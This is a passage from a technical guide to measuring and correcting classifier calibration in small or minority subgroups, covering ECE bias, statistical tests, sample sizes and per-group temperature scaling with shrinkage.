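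Bharti and colleagues avoid this assumption by calculating an upper bound. Their measure of a group's calibration error is roughly its gap multiplied by its share of the population. For a detector that assigns a fraction e of all cases wrongly, the true error is at most

min(e, √(MSE · e)) + the error measured on the detector's group

where MSE is the classifier's mean squared error. On CheXpert, they predicted patients' sex and race from the X-rays, with error rates of 2% to 9% for the groups they list. After they adjusted a decision tree to be calibrated on the predicted groups, the bound for the worst group fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

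The bound is of little use for rare groups. A gap can't exceed 100 points, so a bound of 0.13 on share times gap doesn't limit the gap at all in a group that makes up less than 13% of patients. In the bird example, e is 0.10 and the MSE of the background-only classifier is 0.0475, so the bound is 0.069 + 0.038 = 0.107. Dividing by the minority group's 5% share gives a maximum gap of 214 points.

### Probabilistic group labels

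Some inputs don't fall clearly into one group. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show Waterbirds photographs with both land and water in the background. Their method, PG-DRO, replaces the group label with a probability for each background, which they get from a model trained on a small labelled set. Each image then counts towards a group's loss in proportion to its probability of belonging there:

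loss of group g = (1/ñ_g) Σᵢ qᵢg · ℓᵢ + C/√ñ_g

Here qᵢg is the probability that image i belongs to group g, ℓᵢ is that image's loss, and ñ_g is the sum of qᵢg over images, which acts as the group's size. The last term, whose constant C the user chooses, gives small groups extra weight. As in Group DRO, training minimises the largest group loss.

PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds with background labels for the validation set only, and 89.2% with labels for 5% of that set. Nam and colleagues' method, which assigns each image to a single group, reached 89.0% and 87.1% in the same two settings. Group DRO with background labels for every image reached 90.7%, and the difference between this and PG-DRO's 91.0% is well within the variation between runs.

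The same weights can be used to measure calibration, counting each image's confidence and correctness in proportion to its probability of membership. The measured gap is still diluted. In the bird example, a flagged image has a 32% probability of belonging to the minority group, and an unflagged one has 0.6%. Weighting by those probabilities gives the right group size, 5%, but the background-only classifier's apparent gap is only 24 points, less than the 27 points in the flagged set.

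Weights are still a good choice for ambiguous attributes, and they fit current theory. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) defines a subgroup as a function of the input with values from 0 to 1, which allows partial membership. PG-DRO's groups wouldn't qualify, because they combine a background probability with the true label. A calibration target should use only the background probability.

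### Groups that differ and groups that explain

The group on which a classifier does worse isn't necessarily the right one to use for a repair. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was better at diagnosing one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex didn't help. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as cues for disease. When the test data were balanced for those objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

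They reproduced this situation with handwritten digits, chest X-rays, online comments and CelebA. In each training set, a spurious cue matched the label for 95% of examples in one group and 80% in another, and the groups differed in a second attribute, such as the patient's sex. In the test set, the cue was unrelated to the label. They trained 306 models using four repair methods and up to 15 ways of forming groups. The table shows average results for Group DRO and resampling, which draws equally from each group.

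| Groups used for the repair | Lower accuracy of the two second-attribute groups | Gap between the two groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Label and cue | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Label, cue and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 |

For example, grouping by label and cue worked better than grouping by sex for reducing the gap between men and women. The small drops below standard training in the table are within the variation between runs. Across all four methods, though, groups based on the second attribute reduced performance on the balanced test set in 10 of 16 experiments. Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference. Group DRO and resampling performed noticeably worse only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong.

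Alloula and colleagues attribute these results to how closely reweighting the groups can make the training data match the balanced test data. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.527 without reweighting. It stayed at 0.527 with groups based on the second attribute, but fell to 0.113 with groups based on label and cue, and to 0 with groups based on all three. Its absolute correlation with performance was between 0.73 and 0.97. Calculating the divergence requires knowing the test distribution, which people rarely do. All four datasets were also partly artificial.

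The study didn't measure calibration, where choosing the wrong groups causes a different problem. Suppose half the bird photographs come from a site where the background is right 95% of the time and half from a site where it is right 80% of the time. A background-only classifier with 87.5% confidence everywhere is calibrated overall, but its confidence is off by 7.5 points at each site. Recalibrating by site corrects both errors, so the classifier passes every check by site. But on images whose cues conflict, it is still overconfident by 27 points at the first site and 49 at the second.

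*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between subgroups can mislead even with unlimited data and a model that fits well. It recommends adding comparisons that control for other variables, chosen based on how the data were generated.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down each suspected cue and why it goes with the label in the training data. If the classifier does worse on some recorded group, such as one hospital, look for what differs in its images before using that group for a repair.
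2. On labelled test data, report accuracy and average confidence for every combination of label and cue. Treat these figures as a measure of harm.
3. For recalibration, use only groups that one can identify before knowing the answer. Include the images whose cues conflict as well as each value of the cue.
4. If a model assigns the groups, label a random sample by hand, estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity, and work out what share of the flagged cases truly belong. When that share is low, the measured gap probably understates the real one.
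5. Set the detector's threshold according to its use. A strict threshold gives purer groups for measuring calibration, while a looser one finds more of the minority cases for retraining.
6. Count the cases in each group, because small groups give noisy estimates.

Alloula and colleagues' results with random groups suggest that it is better not to attempt a group-based repair when nobody can name a plausible cue. An automatic search for miscalibrated groups is an alternative, but it can find only groups that can be identified from its inputs.

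## Measuring calibration error in a small group

Small groups give noisy estimates of calibration error, and the noise biases ECE upward. Chance moves each bin's accuracy away from its confidence, and ECE counts every such deviation as error. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, and the training set has 56. A perfectly calibrated classifier with about 80% confidence would still have a measured ECE of about 9 points on 133 images.

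### Why ECE is too high on few examples

Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence close to 80% and is right 80% of the time in the long run. Ten bins of equal size hold 13.3 of the 133 images each, so the accuracy in one bin has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 13.3), or 11 points. Some bins come out too high and others too low, but the absolute values in the ECE formula stop these deviations from cancelling. A normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), about 0.8σ. For a perfectly calibrated classifier this gives

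expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) · √(p(1 − p) · B / n)

where p is the confidence, B the number of bins and n the number of images. The result is 8.8 points for the 133 images and 2.9 points for all 1,199 validation images. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities instead of using the normal approximation gives 8.9 points for the 133. This value is the noise floor of the measurement. It grows with the square root of the number of bins, from 2.8 points with one bin to 10.7 with fifteen.

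The next table applies the same calculation to a classifier that is equally overconfident in every bin, with 80% confidence throughout.

| True overconfidence (points) | Expected ECE on 133 images | Expected ECE on 1,199 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.8 | 20.0 |

On 133 images, ECE varies by about 2 points from one sample to the next even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A classifier that is 5 points overconfident is therefore hard to tell from a perfectly calibrated one.

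Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding, because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the error distribution onto the positive half. If a bin's true gap is e and its measured gap has standard error σ, the average of the absolute measured gap is

σ√(2/π) · exp(−e² / 2σ²) + |e| · (2Φ(|e| / σ) − 1)

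where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overestimate is 0.80σ when the true gap is zero, 0.17σ when it equals one standard error and 0.02σ when it equals two. The bias is thus worst for the models that are best calibrated.

Measured calibration error can be inflated in a small sample. One demonstration used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack patients, and a model that predicts death within 30 days. The error was the average absolute distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal, a measure similar to ECE. On random samples of 500 patients, it averaged 1.30 percentage points, barely above the 1.20 points that a perfectly calibrated model would have produced. On 32,000 patients, the same model's error was 0.44 points.

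Small samples inflate ECE much less when the true error is large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, reports ECE on random subsets of a 771-item dataset. Average ECE fell only from 26.3 points with 50 items to 24.0 with 500, while the standard deviation fell from 3.8 to 0.8. The 0.8 understates how much ECE would vary across new samples of 500, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items share most of their items.

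The signed gap avoids the bias because it involves no absolute value. At 80% model confidence, its standard error is √(0.16 / n), which is 3.5 points for 133 images and 5.3 points for 56. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. However, opposite errors within the group can cancel.

### Worst-group figures

Reporting the worst group's ECE adds a second upward bias, because the maximum favors groups whose ECE is inflated by noise. If ten groups of 133 images were all perfectly calibrated, their measured ECEs would average about 9 points, but the largest of the ten would average about 12. With twenty groups, the largest would average nearly 13. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the maximum over 10 to 20 groups per dataset. Those groups overlap and so share some of their noise, which weakens the effect somewhat.

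The problem is worse when groups differ in size. In the Waterbirds validation set, the two landbird groups have 467 and 466 images and a noise floor of 4.7 points at 80% confidence, compared with 8.8 for the two smaller waterbird groups. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have a worst-group ECE of about 10 points, and the worst group would nearly always be one of the waterbird groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn of the same problem in fairness audits, where the largest group can be more than ten times the size of the smallest, so a raw comparison mixes differences in calibration with differences in sample size.

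Two models' worst-group ECEs may not be comparable even on the same images, because the noise floor depends on confidence. For ten equal-sized bins on 133 images, the floor is about 5 points at 95% confidence and about 11 points at 60%. A repair that correctly lowers a model's confidence on a hard group therefore also raises the floor, so the change in ECE understates the improvement. With equal-width bins, the floor also depends on how many bins the model's confidences fall into. A model whose confidences all exceed 90% puts every image in one bin, where the floor is only 1.5 points. The worst group may also be different for each model.

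Such errors can change which recalibration method is chosen. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) chose among three methods for each of ten networks, using a smooth curve fitted to each network's results as the reference. The usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, led to the same choice as the reference for 3 of the networks, and their own less biased estimator did so for 7.

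### Better bins and corrected estimators

The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of images. Networks give most images very high confidence, so most equal-width bins are nearly empty and their accuracies are very noisy. On simulated data modelled on three image datasets, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had lower bias for every binned estimator they tried.

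Their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, also chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. The reasoning is that accuracy should rise with confidence, so a fall probably means the bins have become too small.

The assumption that accuracy rises with confidence is doubtful in a minority group. A network that relies on the background may be most confident when the background is most typical of the wrong class, and those are the images it is most likely to get wrong. The sweep would then stop at a single bin and return the absolute difference between the group's average confidence and its accuracy. This is a sensible fallback, but it would hide any fall in accuracy as confidence rises.

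Debiased estimators keep the bins and subtract the expected noise. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed one that meteorologists had developed for the squared calibration error:

Σₘ (nₘ / n) · [ (confₘ − accₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1) ]

The last term estimates how much of the squared gap comes from chance. For example, a bin of 13 images with 80% confidence and 9 correct answers has a gap of 10.8 points, or 0.0116 when squared. Subtracting the last term, 0.0178, leaves −0.0062. Negative and positive bin values offset each other in the sum, and the total is right on average.

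Kumar and colleagues proved that, to measure the squared error within a constant factor, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of samples proportional to the number of bins, B, and the debiased one a number proportional to √B, so the advantage is largest with many bins. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with 10 bins, the results were mixed, although the debiased estimator avoided very bad estimates. The square root of the debiased estimate is a root-mean-square gap, which is not interchangeable with ECE because it weights large gaps more heavily.

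For ECE itself, they proposed estimating the bias by simulation. The method draws a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the measured accuracy, recomputes the ECE, repeats this many times, and subtracts the average increase from the measured ECE. They call this a heuristic and offer no guarantee. It can fail in small groups, because if a bin has only 13 images and all are correct, its simulated accuracy never varies and the bin gets no correction. A perfectly calibrated model with 95% confidence on each image would get all 13 right about half the time.

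This kind of correction also tends to be too small when the true error is near zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues attribute this to the method treating the measured gap, which noise has already inflated, as the true gap. Their alternative, global inversion, uses a single factor k between 0 and 1, chosen so that true gaps of k times the measured ones would, on average, produce the measured total. If the measured total is below the noise floor, k is 0 and so is the corrected error. The method needs only a gap and a standard error at each point, so it also works with bins.

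In their simulations of perfectly calibrated models, with samples of 250 to 4,000 and a common smoothing method, global inversion reduced the average estimate from 2.45 points to 0.83. The better of two simpler corrections reduced it to 1.39. For miscalibrated models, global inversion removed 72% of the bias but left the typical distance from the truth almost unchanged, at 1.24 points against 1.27. No correction adds information to a sample of 56 images. A debiased estimate also doesn't replace a calibration test. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops such a test, found no clear relation between debiased error values and test results for recalibrated image networks.

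### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Using fewer bins reduces noise but hides more of the calibration error. Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned error can never exceed the true error, because overconfidence at one end of a bin offsets underconfidence at the other. In their worst case, the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 49 points. On ImageNet, a recalibrated network appeared to have an error of about 2 points with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found that the true error was at least twice that. They used 25,000 images for that measurement, and a group of 133 is too small for such fine bins.

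Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a kernel, a weighting function that spreads each image's error over nearby confidences. Writing pᵢ for the confidence of image i and yᵢ for 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, the smooth ECE is

∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ) · (yᵢ − pᵢ) | dt

where K is a Gaussian bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the possible range. The estimate no longer jumps when a confidence crosses a bin boundary. The method sets the width of the curve automatically, though *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05 to make the results more comparable with those from bins of that width.

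Smooth ECE still takes an absolute value, so it also has a noise floor. If confidences are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, smooth ECE with a kernel width of 0.05 is about as noisy as ECE with three bins, and a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average smooth ECE of nearly 5 points on 133 images. Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel when they occur at confidence levels within about a kernel's width of each other.

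Cutoff calibration error, from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), requires neither bins nor a kernel. It sums the errors over every possible interval of confidence and keeps the largest total:

max over intervals I of | (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) · 1[pᵢ ∈ I] |

The interval-based measure's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, like that of a simple average. Its noise floor on 133 images at around 80% confidence is a little over 5 points. If a group is overconfident above 90% and underconfident below, an interval can cover either error without the other canceling it. But a short interval contributes little to the total, so the measure can miss a severe error that affects only a few images.

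None of these measures can separate images that have the same confidence, such as those with agreeing and conflicting cues under the background-only classifier, so the only way to separate them is to split the group.

### Slope and intercept

A recalibration curve with two parameters describes the direction of the error and uses all the images at once. One fits a logistic regression of whether each prediction is correct on the classifier's confidence c:

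log(a / (1 − a)) = α + β · log(c / (1 − c))

where a is the probability of being correct. Perfect calibration means an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means that the classifier is overconfident throughout. A slope below 1 with a zero intercept means that its confidence is too extreme, and for two classes this is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

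If the confidence is 80% and the accuracy is 70%, fixing the slope at 1 gives an intercept of −0.54, with a standard error of about 0.19 on 133 images. The slope is harder to estimate because a precise estimate needs confidences that vary. It is undetermined for the background-only classifier, which always reports 95%. A group that the classifier gets entirely wrong has no finite intercept. The regression also misses curved errors, such as confidence that is too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

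Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compare groups by the differences in their signed gaps and in their intercepts. They chose these measures over ECE because unequal group sizes don't bias them. On Adult, a census dataset, the difference in signed gaps was 2 points after standard training and 23 points after training that removed group information from the network's internal representation.

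Signed differences don't have this bias. Parikh and colleagues report absolute values, which brings some of it back by making negative differences positive. For two perfectly calibrated groups of 133 and 467 images at 80% confidence, the absolute difference in gaps would average about 3 points.

### Intervals

The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the group, with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. This interval works reasonably well for the signed gap. To compare two models, one computes the measure for both on the same resampled images each time and records the difference.

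The plain bootstrap works badly for ECE because every resample adds new noise to the noise already in the data. On 133 images with ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average measured ECE of 9 points and an average bootstrapped ECE of about 12. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the interval can never include zero, because an average of absolute values is always positive. They suggest applying a bias correction inside each resample. If that correction is global inversion, some resamples give an ECE of exactly zero, so the interval can include zero. They have not yet studied how often such intervals contain the true value.

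Methods that estimate noise from the observed results are unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the Wald test, which plugs the observed proportion into the variance formula, underestimates the variance in these cases and so finds differences in small subgroups too often. The paper proposes a Bayesian test based on counts instead. The bootstrap has the same problem, because if a group has no correct predictions, neither does any resample of it. An exact binomial interval is a simple solution. If a classifier gets 0 of 56 images right, the interval for its accuracy runs from 0% to 6.4%, and subtracting each end from the average confidence gives an interval for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

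An upper bound on calibration error shows how bad the calibration could be. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) derives such a bound for two-class classifiers that holds on finite data. The bound assumes that the true frequency, as a function of the predicted probability, has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to a limited total. The paper also describes a small change to the classifier that makes a bound possible without that assumption.

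### Testing against simulated perfect calibration

The noise floor depends on the group's size, the confidences and the bins, so it is safest to simulate it for each case. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) traces this idea to consistency sampling and builds its own test on that method. A version for one group works as follows.

1. Compute the chosen measure, such as ECE, on the group.
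2. Keep every image's confidence but replace its result with a random one, correct with a probability equal to the confidence.
3. Recompute the measure with the same bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

Comparing the observed ECE with the simulated values accounts for the upward bias because the simulated values share it. The average simulated value is the noise floor, which one can report next to the ECE. In the running example with 133 images and ten bins, the ECE would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level.

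The errors a test can detect depend on the measure it uses. If the classifier is 10 points overconfident throughout, the ECE test detects this about 60% of the time and a test on the signed gap about 80% of the time. If it is instead 15 points overconfident in half the bins and 15 points underconfident in the others, the signed gap is zero, so a test on it almost never detects the error, while the ECE test does about 90% of the time. An older alternative, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, compares observed and expected counts in each bin using a chi-squared distribution. That approximation is poor with bins of a dozen images, so simulation is preferable.

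The simulation makes sense only for groups that don't depend on the true label. It would reject even the best predictor from the two cues for the group of waterbirds on land, so a p-value against perfect calibration has no useful meaning for that group.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. At the 5% level, tests of ten independent, perfectly calibrated groups give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and tests of twenty groups do so 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of groups. With ten groups of 133 images, the signed gap must exceed 9.7 points to be significant, up from 6.8 for a single group. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap.

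A simulation can account for the overlap between groups. Each round simulates results for all images, divides every group's gap by its standard error, and keeps the largest ratio. The real ratios are then compared with the distribution of these maxima. Dividing by the standard error stops the smallest group from dominating the maxima.

An audit can also check subgroups without a list of them made in advance. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) audits skin cancer classifiers with a CUSUM test, which checks all the subgroups in the audit data in a single pass. Searching more groups raises the threshold for detecting an error, because the test has to allow for the largest error that chance would produce among them. Multicalibration methods, which find miscalibrated groups and correct their predictions, also need many samples.

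### Sample sizes

The table shows roughly how many images a group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given overconfidence at the 5% level. The calculations are for a classifier that reports 80% confidence and is equally overconfident on all kinds of image in the group. They use normal approximations, which are crude below about 50 images.

| Overconfidence (points) | Signed gap, one group chosen in advance | Signed gap, ten groups with Bonferroni | ECE with ten equal-sized bins, one group |
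|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530 | 890 | 970 |
| 10 | 140 | 230 | 230 |
| 20 | 36 | 60 | 55 |

Halving the smallest detectable gap takes about four times as many images. The 133 validation images of waterbirds on land are almost enough to detect a gap of 10 points, and the 182 validation images of blond men in CelebA are enough to detect a gap of about 9. With 56 images, the smallest detectable gap is about 16 points.

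The required sample size is smaller for more confident classifiers, because their results should vary less. In a random sample of 1,000 images from the two-cue example, 140 have conflicting cues. The background-only classifier's calibration gap on those images is 27 points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 35, so a sample of that size is easily large enough to detect it.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, tests with fewer than 500 samples reliably detected only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took over 10,000 samples. The simulations used ECE-type measures and a model whose confidences were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an error that varied across that range. A test on the signed gap does better when the error has the same sign throughout the group.

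### A reporting checklist

1. Measure calibration on images that played no part in fitting, since a temperature fitted to a small group can overfit it.
2. For every group, give the number of images, the average confidence, the accuracy and the signed gap with a 95% interval.
3. When reporting ECE, state the type and number of bins, and give the simulated noise floor for that group next to it.
4. Compare models on the same groups and the same images, using an interval for the difference. Don't compare their worst-group ECEs alone.
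5. State how many groups were examined, including those with unremarkable results, and correct for that number.
6. Plot the signed errors against confidence for groups of a few hundred images or more, to look for opposite errors that a single number hides.
7. If a test finds nothing, state the smallest gap that it had an 80% chance of detecting.

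## Recalibrating group by group

Group-wise recalibration fits a separate correction for each group, using only that group's part of the calibration set, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel across groups. However, it requires knowing the group of every case, both when fitting the corrections and when applying them, and each correction is fitted to fewer cases.

### One temperature per group

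Per-group temperature scaling works as follows.

1. Divide the cases into groups that don't overlap and that one can recognise without knowing the label. Overlapping groups need the methods of the next section.
2. Record the logits, the true label and the group of every case in the calibration set.
3. For each group, find the T that gives the smallest average log loss on that group's cases.
4. For a new case, work out its group and divide its logits by that group's T.
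5. Measure the result, group by group, on cases that played no part in the fit.

Fitting a temperature for each group requires examples with known labels and groups, but using it at prediction time requires only the group. One could fit a temperature for waterbirds on land but never apply it to new images, because identifying that group requires knowing the label.

In the two-cue example, the background-only classifier gets T = 3.94 on images whose cues conflict and T = 0.57 on the rest, which corrects its confidence to 67.9% and 99.4%, respectively. The average log loss falls from 0.199 to 0.119, the lowest possible with these two cues. The classifier still ignores the shape, but the shape now affects its confidence because the group depends on it.

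A similar pair of errors occurs in practice. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several listed answers. They grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options. On the 270 questions with twelve options, Laya's average confidence was 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%. On the 681 multiple-choice questions with three to five options, its average confidence was 63.3% and its accuracy was 68.7%. The temperatures fitted to these two groups were 4.20 and 0.75, respectively. The table gives results, in percentage points, on questions left out of the fit.

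| Recalibration | ECE, all questions | Average of the groups' ECEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| One temperature for all | 17.3 | 21.0 |
| One temperature per group | 3.9 | 7.3 |

The single temperature, 2.43, made even the overall ECE worse. This can happen because the fit minimises log loss rather than ECE, and a few very confident mistakes on the twelve-option questions add more to that loss than mild underconfidence on many others.

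These groups need no annotation, since the number of options is visible in the question, but they are crude. Among questions with three to five options, the signed gap ranged from −22 points for Japanese texts to +15 for Arabic ones, so one temperature can't correct both. Another limitation is that a language model wrote and labelled all the questions. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh, the average group ECE was 9.9 points instead of 7.3, and calibration got worse on two of the sets.

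They also show why it is better to save logits than probabilities. Their probabilities were rounded to four decimals, so many became exactly zero, and the fitted temperature for the twelve-option group ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on which small number replaced the zeros.

Separate temperatures help little when the groups need similar ones. In *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) fitted one temperature for each of two groups, defined for example by sex or race, on seven tabular datasets. The ECE fell by 0.25% to 2.29% of its previous value, far too little to distinguish from noise on test sets of about 60 to 660 cases.

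### When the group must be predicted

Some methods define groups by a quantity they can compute for any input. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that predictions on atypical inputs are less accurate and more overconfident, so it groups inputs by how atypical they are and fits a temperature for each group. This may miss a minority group such as ducks in forests, where the bird and the background are each common and only the combination is rare. *MT-CC* (2026) learns the grouping rule together with the temperatures, for networks that learn new classes in stages. In one comparison, the learned groups gave an ECE of 4.49 points, compared with 5.54 for groups based on confidence alone.

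If the groups are images with conflicting cues and images with agreeing cues, a detector has to recognise the conflicts in new images. Suppose it flags 90% of the conflicts and 5% of the other images. In 1,000 images with 140 conflicts, it flags 126 conflicts and 43 other images. If its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier is right on 75.9% of the flagged images and 98.9% of the rest.

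The temperatures should therefore be fitted on the detector's groups, even if correct group labels are available for the calibration set. This gives T = 2.57 and T = 0.66, which calibrate the classifier on both flagged and unflagged images. With T = 3.94, fitted on the true conflicts, the classifier would be 8 points underconfident on the flagged images. Even with the temperatures from the detector's groups, it remains 10 points overconfident on the true conflicts, compared with 27 points without recalibration. The remaining overconfidence arises because the detector misses some conflicts and mixes the others with easier images.

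A detector that reports a probability q of a conflict allows finer adjustment. Under the same assumption, the right confidence for the background-only classifier is

q · 67.9% + (1 − q) · 99.4%

This formula requires the detector's own probabilities to be calibrated.

### The 50% limit

Even when a group has its own temperature, a two-class classifier's confidence can't fall below 50%. If the classifier is wrong more often than right in that group, the best temperature is infinite and the classifier is still overconfident.

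The two-cue example reaches this limit if the shape is right 97% of the time instead of 90%. The cues then conflict in 7.7% of images, and the background is right in only 37% of those. Recalibration can lower the background-only classifier's confidence on those images no further than 50%, which is still 13 points too high.

Platt scaling adds an intercept, b. In its usual two-class form, it replaces the logit s of one class, say waterbird, with a · s + b and applies the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) to get a probability. The per-group version fits a and b separately for each group and has the same requirements for fitting and prediction.

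Adding an intercept to the waterbird logit doesn't help here because it pushes all predictions towards the same class. When bird and background conflict, the classifier wrongly predicts "waterbird" for landbirds on water as often as it wrongly predicts "landbird" for waterbirds on land. There are two ways to correct this.

- Split the conflicts by background. On duck-shaped birds in front of land, the intercept b = 3.48 with a = 1 raises the probability of a waterbird from 5% to 63%.
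- Apply the intercept to the confidence instead of the class logit, using the regression of correctness on confidence from the previous section. With a slope of 1, an intercept of −3.48 lowers the confidence on all conflicts from 95% to 37%.

With two classes, a confidence of 37% means the other label is more likely, at 63%. Switching to that label raises accuracy on the conflicting examples from 37% to 63% and overall accuracy from 95% to 97%. The corrected classifier follows the shape whenever the cues conflict, so it is a different predictor. Anyone who recalibrates with an intercept therefore has to decide whether the new probabilities may change the predicted label.

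Platt scaling on the confidence has a second parameter, so it needs more data than temperature scaling. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling worked nearly as well with 10 labelled questions per group as with 320. Platt scaling needed about 20 questions per group to come close and did better with 40 or more. With 320, its average group ECE was 4.6 points, against 7.8 for temperature scaling. The fit can also fail when nearly all of a group's confidences are close to 100%. In one such group, a standard fitting algorithm produced slopes as large as 79,820 until Khan and Misri limited its step size. When confidence hardly varies within a group, it is safer to fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept.

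### Shrinking small groups towards the shared fit

A group's own parameter is unbiased but noisy if the group is small, while the parameter fitted to all cases is stable but may be wrong for the group. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two:

θ = w · θ_group + (1 − w) · θ_shared, with w = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of calibration cases in the group, and λ is the number of cases at which the group's own estimate gets half the weight. For temperature scaling, θ = 1/T is a natural choice because the method multiplies the logits by 1/T. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) applies this formula to a related problem with λ = 50, so the weight on a group's own estimate ranges from 0.39 for a group of 32 to 0.88 for a group of 355.

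Suppose the calibration set has 200 images, of which 28 have conflicting cues. The background-only classifier should be right on 19 of these but happens to be right on 16, and a result this low or lower occurs about one time in six. Another group, the images with a jetty, also has 28. The jetty makes no difference to the classifier, so its true accuracy on this group is 95%, but it happens to be right on only 25 images, which is about as unlikely. The shared temperature is 1.

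| Group | True accuracy | Confidence, shared T | Confidence, λ = 50 | Confidence, λ = 1 | Confidence, own T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues conflict | 67.9% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| Jetty | 95.0% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 89.3% |

Strong shrinkage (λ = 50) removes most of the noise from the jetty group, but it also removes most of the correction for the conflicts, which remain 20 points overconfident. Weak shrinkage keeps most of both the correction and the noise.

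Rafe and Das derive the weight that minimises the expected squared error. If the shared parameter is known precisely, their formula reduces to λ = σ² / b², where b is the true difference between the group and shared parameters and σ² is the variance that one case contributes. For the conflicts, σ² is 4.6 and b is 2.2, measured in log-odds of being correct, so the best λ is about 1. A λ of 50 would suit a group whose accuracy differs from the shared confidence by only about 3 points.

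Because b is unknown in advance, a practical choice is the λ with the lowest log loss in cross-validation. Typical groups dominate that loss, however, and a group chosen because a cue misleads there isn't typical. Such a group should have its own smaller λ, or no shrinkage once it has a few dozen cases.

The same idea can be part of the fit itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) recalibrates forecasts on questions from nine sources with a shared slope and intercept plus an offset δ for each source:

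p = σ(a · logit(p̂) + b + δ_source)

The fit adds a penalty of λ Σ δ² to the log loss, which pulls the offsets of small sources towards zero. The forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from a prediction market and underconfident on those from an economic database, and one shared intercept couldn't correct both.

### Evidence from prediction sets

The risk in small groups is better documented for prediction sets. A prediction set lists every answer that fits well enough, instead of giving one answer with a probability. Conformal prediction, the usual way to build these sets, scores how badly the true answer fits in each calibration case and uses roughly the 90th percentile of those scores as the cutoff. About 90% of new sets then contain the true answer, a share called the hit rate here. Like confidence, the hit rate can be right overall but wrong within a group, and the obvious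 fix is a separate cutoff for each group.

Rafe and Das tried this on a survey of 4,591 Americans, predicting on a five-step scale how positive each person expected AI's impact to be. They formed twelve groups by race and education, each with 32 to 355 people in the calibration set, and repeated the analysis on 100 random splits. For their strongest model, the gap between the highest and lowest group hit rates averaged 13.5 points with one shared cutoff, 14.7 with separate cutoffs, and 13.3 with shrinkage.

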